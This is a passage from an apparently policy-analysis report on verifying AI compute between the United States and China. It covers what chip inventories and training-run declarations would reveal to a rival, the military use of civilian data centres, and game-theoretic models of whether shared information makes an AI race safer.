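The public record looks more like gradual progress so far. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. If that pattern continued, a rival that did nothing would have a similar model before most of the delays in the table ended. The pattern could change if AI systems took over enough of AI research to speed up their own development, since a country a few months ahead might then keep pulling away. A training run's finish date would matter a great deal to a government that expected this.

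Daley's warning agreement partly avoids the problem, because a leader that expected a small lead to last would be unlikely to sign it. But beliefs can change after governments sign. Daley notes that improvements in AI can alter how decisive governments expect the race to be, and so whether disclosure reassures them or is destabilizing. A disclosure schedule that seemed harmless at first could look like a deadline a few months later, so an agreement that lets a party quickly stop future declarations would be safer than one that commits it for years.

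### Turning civilian chips to military work

Armed forces already rent commercial computing. Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on the public cloud, and Amazon hosts the US military's Maven Smart System, according to RUSI. The US military also has a $9 billion cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026), a retired American general warns that a shortage of compute would be "catastrophic".

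A government that needed more compute could take over chips that serve civilians. Suppose China's armed forces normally use 5% of the 1.8 million H100e in the country, or 90,000, and the government raises their share to half, or 900,000, in a crisis. By the earlier estimate for long tasks, the armed forces would then be running about 1.6 million copies of a large model, up from about 160,000.

How quickly the change could happen depends on the type of work and whether the chips have to move. A server can load a trillion-weight model in minutes, and RUSI notes that cloud companies can move work between regions more or less seamlessly. For military tasks that use no secret data, a government might therefore need only days, mostly to give orders and stop other customers' work. Classified work would take longer because it needs secure buildings, separate networks and cleared staff. If the chips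 themselves had to move, the delay could be weeks. Yandex took up to 18 days to move its supercomputers out of the damaged sites, and they were still not running by then.

A rival could use an inventory of chips to work out the most computing power a country could mobilise, but not how quickly. The upper limit is useful for long-term planning, such as deciding how much to spend on cyber defence, and the public estimates already give a rough figure. Speed could affect the outcome of a short war. If an attacker knew that its opponent needed 30 days to convert civilian chips to military use, it could plan a campaign to end in 20, but that plan would fail if the opponent needed only three days.

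Daley expects monitors to learn this speed, but they would need technical details that the simple declaration form leaves out. Inspectors could also learn a good deal by seeing whether a commercial site already had secure rooms and a connection to military networks. Satellites can't see inside the buildings, so this information would be new, which is a good reason to keep inspectors away from everything except the chips.

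Regularly updated declarations would reveal a mobilisation once it began, if they had to state how the chips were being used. A rival would then have a few days to put its forces on alert or attack first. It might get similar warning without an agreement, because a government that took half of its country's AI chips would leave millions of customers with slow or missing services. An increase in the government's share from 5% to 10% would be much easier to hide from the public and would show up only in the declarations.

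### Sites with military or intelligence work

Iran attacked data centres in March, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used them for military work. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where they keep each client's data. Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that one purpose of the strikes was to find out what role the sites played.

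The US military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude, but it didn't disclose whether Iran's attacks on Amazon facilities had affected its operations, according to *Iran Struck AWS Facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted* reported that Iran said in July it was still targeting Amazon's Bahrain site because the company supported the American military's use of AI.

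A list of the sites that do military work would have let Iran choose its targets much better, and could also have changed the sites' legal status. RUSI explains that the laws of war protect a data centre that does only civilian work, but one that also serves an army can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States made the Gulf sites dual use by using them for its military.

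The list would go out of date quickly for ordinary cloud work, which the operator can move after the first attack or even before it. Classified work can run in fewer places. A rival that knew which handful of buildings processed a country's satellite images or intercepted messages could do serious damage by striking them at the start of a war. It would also know where to send spies in peacetime. Of all the facts that AI monitoring might reveal, which buildings do the classified work comes closest to deciding a conflict on its own, because a rival could act on it at once and has few other ways to learn it.

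A verifier could assemble a list of a country's sensitive sites from gaps in other data, even though no sensible agreement would ask for one. A government that refuses to account for the chips at certain sites, or keeps inspectors out of them, marks those sites as sensitive. It could reduce this risk by reporting a single national total for exempt chips, or by also exempting some unimportant sites.

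### Exposed weaknesses

A rival could also learn from monitoring that a country was weaker than it seemed, as the British feared in 1932 that inspectors would discover their storehouses were empty. For AI, the weakness might be many broken chips or too few spares. Russia was already short of chips and electricity before the October strikes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), so every chip it lost would be hard to replace.

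If American officials learned from an inspection that China had almost no reserve of foreign memory, they would know that tighter export controls would hurt China immediately, and they could act on this without going to war. But public analysts already estimate that Huawei's stockpile will run out this year, so an inspection would mostly confirm this. Officials would learn more from discovering a high failure rate among Huawei's chips, though the best American response might be to carry on as before.

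### Keeping training apart from military computing

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that countries could avoid most of these dangers in an agreement not to build ASI. It starts from Vaynman and Volpe's two conditions for a likely agreement, that a technology's military uses are easy to recognise and that the technology isn't widespread. AI in general fails on both counts, so the paper considers general arms control for AI unlikely to succeed. An ASI project, it argues, would be easier to control for three reasons:

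- It would need the very largest data centres, which look different from those for most civilian AI.
- Nobody would yet depend on ASI, because it wouldn't exist.
- Governments could keep ASI training clusters away from the chips that run military AI, so inspectors at the training sites would see few military secrets.

The paper describes this separation as a relatively minor effort. It adds that an agreement would be so valuable that governments should accept some leaks.

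Daley describes a harder case, in which one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Companies use clusters for several purposes because idle chips are expensive. A developer whose training run ends in mid-October can use the same chips for inference for the rest of the year. Separating military from civilian work wouldn't prevent this if the inference was for civilian customers. If military work takes only 5% of a country's chips, moving it to separate buildings would be a modest expense, so *The Manhattan Trap* is probably right about the cost in peacetime.

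The separation would be a greater burden in a crisis. A government that wanted to move half its chips to military work would have to break the separation, expel the inspectors, or leave the monitored clusters alone. Leaving them alone would mean giving up much of the extra capacity that civilian chips provide in an emergency.

Separation also leaves the military sites unchecked, although their chips can train models too. If a country exempted 90,000 H100e and could run them all together at 40% utilisation, they would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

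| Limit on a training run | Time for the exempt chips to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose | Under 8 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 321 days |

A rival could tolerate the exemption under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, especially if the exempt chips were at several sites with slow connections between them. Under the stricter limit, it would instead ask to inspect the buildings that separation was meant to protect. *The Manhattan Trap* acknowledges in a footnote that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make control harder. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold in a year, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ to prevent the same model, and the exempt chips could reach the new limit in about a month. The separation might therefore work when governments sign the agreement but fail a year or two later.

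Military and civilian users also increasingly rely on the same models. The US military's unclassified Claude, for example, came from a commercial developer. An inspector who watched such a model in training would learn something about a future military system, even if the building contained no military computers.

Separating frontier training from civilian computing could also make training sites more tempting to attack. A cluster that serves banks and hospitals has some protection, because striking it would harm many civilians and might be unlawful. A site that only trained a frontier model would lose that protection, and a rival would know what it was for.

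This last danger depends on the kind of agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* considers a ban on ASI, so if everyone complied, there would be no forbidden run to attack and no finish date to declare. Under Daley's agreement, keeping military work elsewhere would also protect military secrets, but the rival would still learn when and where the most important civilian runs took place.

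## Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

A government that learns its rival's position in the race will usually respond by developing AI faster or slower, not by attacking. If it speeds up, it may skip tests and precautions, and an accident with a very powerful system could harm both countries. In Coe and Vaynman's model, disclosure is dangerous because one side exploits it. Other researchers have modelled how both sides behave once each knows the other's position, and they disagree about whether this knowledge makes a disaster more likely.

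### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

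A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone. With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know:

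- With no information, a team doesn't know even its own capability. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(2e), or the team chooses full safety if that figure is above 1.
- With private information, each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team takes more risk because it would probably lose otherwise.
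- With public information, each team knows both capabilities. If the gap is ∆ and the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by going below s − ∆. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard, which is at least as good once s is no higher than ∆/e. The leader therefore chooses ∆/e, or full safety if the gap is larger than e.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1.

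| Capabilities of the two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When the teams discover that they are close, the leader cuts its safety level from 0.75 to 0.3, but a leader that discovers it is far ahead can take every precaution. On average, the harm in close races outweighs the benefit in the others, so Armstrong and colleagues call this knowledge an information hazard, meaning that people are better off without it.

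Private information isn't always safer than public information, however. If enmity falls to 0.5, the average risk is 19% with private information and 23% with public. If µ also falls to 1, public information is safer, with an average risk of 42% compared with 56% for private. Armstrong and colleagues note that this exception occurs when both enmity and µ are low.

The safest column hardly applies to the United States and China, because each already knows a good deal about its own capabilities. A monitoring agreement would move them from something like private information towards public information.

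### When luck also matters

The team with the higher score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up for two states but let luck affect the result. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability:

P₁ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives an 88% chance of winning when m is 10, but only 60% when m is 2. As m grows without limit, this model approaches the earlier one.

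In the main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Luck matters more as m falls, so cutting corners does less to win even a close race. Two states that know they are close therefore become much more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, and weak ones go on taking risks. Public information also shows a state that is far behind that it has little hope of catching up, even when m is low.

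Disclosure is clearly worse than secrecy only when the race is decisive, enmity is high, and capability matters enough compared with cutting corners. With the simulation's values of µ and enmity, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49% under both private and public information. If µ is 2 instead, the risk is 30% under private information and 38% under public information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the losers' precautions matter as well as the winner's, because losers run dangerous tests too. A state that bears only part of the responsibility for safety gets less benefit from its own caution, which raises the risk regardless of what the states know. When enmity is 0.9 and responsibility is equal, states with no information can choose a safety level up to 45% lower.

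The historical cases fit the theory. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. But these cases illustrate the theory without testing it, because South Africa's neighbours could hardly have raced whatever they knew, and treaty members also receive civilian nuclear technology and fear punishment if they cheat.

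### What verified compute data would change

An inventory of chips is unlikely to reveal a near-tie, because even if China's total compute were at the top of Zakaria's range, the United States would have roughly three times as much.

Run declarations could reveal a near-tie, because a country with fewer chips can match a rival's largest run by putting a larger share of them into one project. In both race models, this is the most dangerous discovery if the race is decisive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. When the states are nearly tied, racing is the only stable outcome unless they consider a catastrophe much worse than losing.

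It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments probably believe it is highly decisive when they express confidence in rapid progress. By that test, decisiveness has risen since 2023, when their article cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now expect to automate AI research by 2028. But two training runs that use the same amount of compute can produce very different models, so a tie in compute should alarm a government less than a tie in capability.

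In both race models, a leader that knows it is far ahead has room to be careful. Whether the laggard also holds back depends on how hostile the two are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard avoids using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable. When the two are very hostile, a larger gap raises the risk instead, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that research. In a similar case, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

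A verified lead could also help the two sides make a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But neither race model allows the laggard to attack. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, one of the few things that would make a rival less likely to attack a superintelligence project is the belief that it can still win. Proof that the rival was hopelessly behind would remove that belief.

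In both models, the race should become safer if a country learns that its rival has far less compute than it feared, because it would have less reason to hurry. For example, American officials might expect China to have 4.8 million H100e and learn from inspectors that it has 1.8 million. If a leader with e = 1 thought the capability gap was 0.3 and learned that it was 0.9, its best safety level would rise from 0.3 to 0.9 once the laggard knew the gap too. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying "I would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to develop one.

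Learning that a rival is weaker than feared may come too late to change much, though. The United States had 40 intercontinental missiles when it learned in 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, and it had more than 1,000 by 1965. Governments would also have to agree to exchange data before they knew what it would show. An inspection could reveal that a rival has more chips than anyone expected, which could make a country that thought its lead was safe speed up.

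### Watching each other over time

In the race models, each side chooses its safety level once. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could do more good if states could respond to each other, since one could then slow down on the condition that the other did too. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this possibility in two papers. They model firms but suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China.

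*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The firms could avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research. But each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, when the other deploys a model. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts, and a longer delay allows a larger lead.

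The paper's formulas give the longest delay at which pacing can last. For illustration, suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 100% a year and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 80% a year. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast as development at full speed, firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and the rate of disaster is constant whenever development is ahead of safety.

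| Rate of disaster when ahead of safety (per year) | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.12 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 7 months |
| 0.20 | 14 months |
| 0.50 or more | Pacing can last at any delay |

Monitoring matters only in the middle rows. Firms race when the danger is small, even if they can see everything, and they can keep holding back without monitoring if the danger is large enough. With a rate of 0.12, a rule that let developers declare a run 90 days after it began would use up almost all of the allowable delay, whereas advance notice would leave a margin. The model also assumes that a new system brings neither profit nor danger until a firm deploys it. AI companies use unreleased systems in their own research, so a hidden lead may be worth more than the model implies.

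Faster news can also do harm. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm can stop development permanently, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. Each firm also fears that the other may be a type that never stops. The paper gives an example in which the chance that the rival is willing to stop at all is only about 8%. If the model's unit of time is a year, the results are as follows:

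- When news takes more than about 28 months on average, both firms stopping at once is one possible outcome. Racing until disaster is another.
- When it takes between about 7 and 28 months, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop. Both race until disaster.
- When it takes less than about 7 months, a firm can gain by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

A monitoring system that was better than nothing but still slow could therefore remove the only safe outcome. This happens only at intermediate levels of trust, and the figures depend on the example. Still, it is a reason to test how quickly a system can confirm that a rival has stopped. Compute monitoring might confirm that a large run had ended, but it would be less able to show that a developer had stopped improving its models in other ways.

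### Why a leader may refuse to give warning

Daley thinks both countries might want mutual warning if they both expect AI development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency response to a surprise would harm them more than concealment would help them.

A simple calculation shows why the second condition matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a surprise would force the leading country into an emergency response, losing it 10 units of value, and that an exchange of warnings would prevent this. The exchange then has an expected benefit to the leader of 3 units. If a lasting monopoly is worth 100 units, the leader should refuse the exchange whenever giving warning would reduce its chance of a monopoly by more than 3 percentage points. If a lead lasts only months and is worth 10 units, the leader should refuse only if giving warning would reduce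 its chance of that lead by more than 30 points. The laggard has no such conflict, because a warning protects it from surprise and gives it time to respond.

Daley considers mutual warning most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. Declarations could reduce that uncertainty. Two governments might sign an agreement because each was unsure how long the American lead would last, and then learn from the first few reports that China couldn't build chips fast enough to catch up. The United States would then have less reason to stay in the agreement.

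*The Manhattan Trap* gives a confident leader one reason not to refuse: a rival might attack to stop its project. On that view, the leader should want an agreement because it expects a decisive advantage. But the paper recommends that both sides give up their projects, a much larger concession than announcing them.

### Where the models fit the data badly

In the race models, capability includes everything that helps a state develop the technology, but a declaration covers only chips. The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese researchers as very inventive despite having far less computing power. If American officials treated a sevenfold lead in chips as a sevenfold lead in capability, they might feel safe in a race that was close. Chinese officials who made the same mistake might think they were further behind than they were, and take more risks to catch up.

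The two-state models also leave out competition within each country. Proof that China was far behind would not slow the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models a two-player race, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. In the earlier example with µ = 2 and e = 1, five teams with public information have a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 42% for two. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing the same resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. They also find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

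Monitoring also gives a state only a rough estimate of its rival's capability, whereas the race models assume it knows either the exact level or nothing. Suppose one country's largest cluster has 1.3 times the power of its rival's, and it estimates the rival's from satellite images with an error of up to a factor of 1.4. It could conclude that it is slightly behind, that it has 1.8 times its rival's power, or anything in between. If it thought it was behind, it might cut corners on safety to catch up when it was already ahead. An exact figure would correct that mistake, but both countries would then also know that the race was close.
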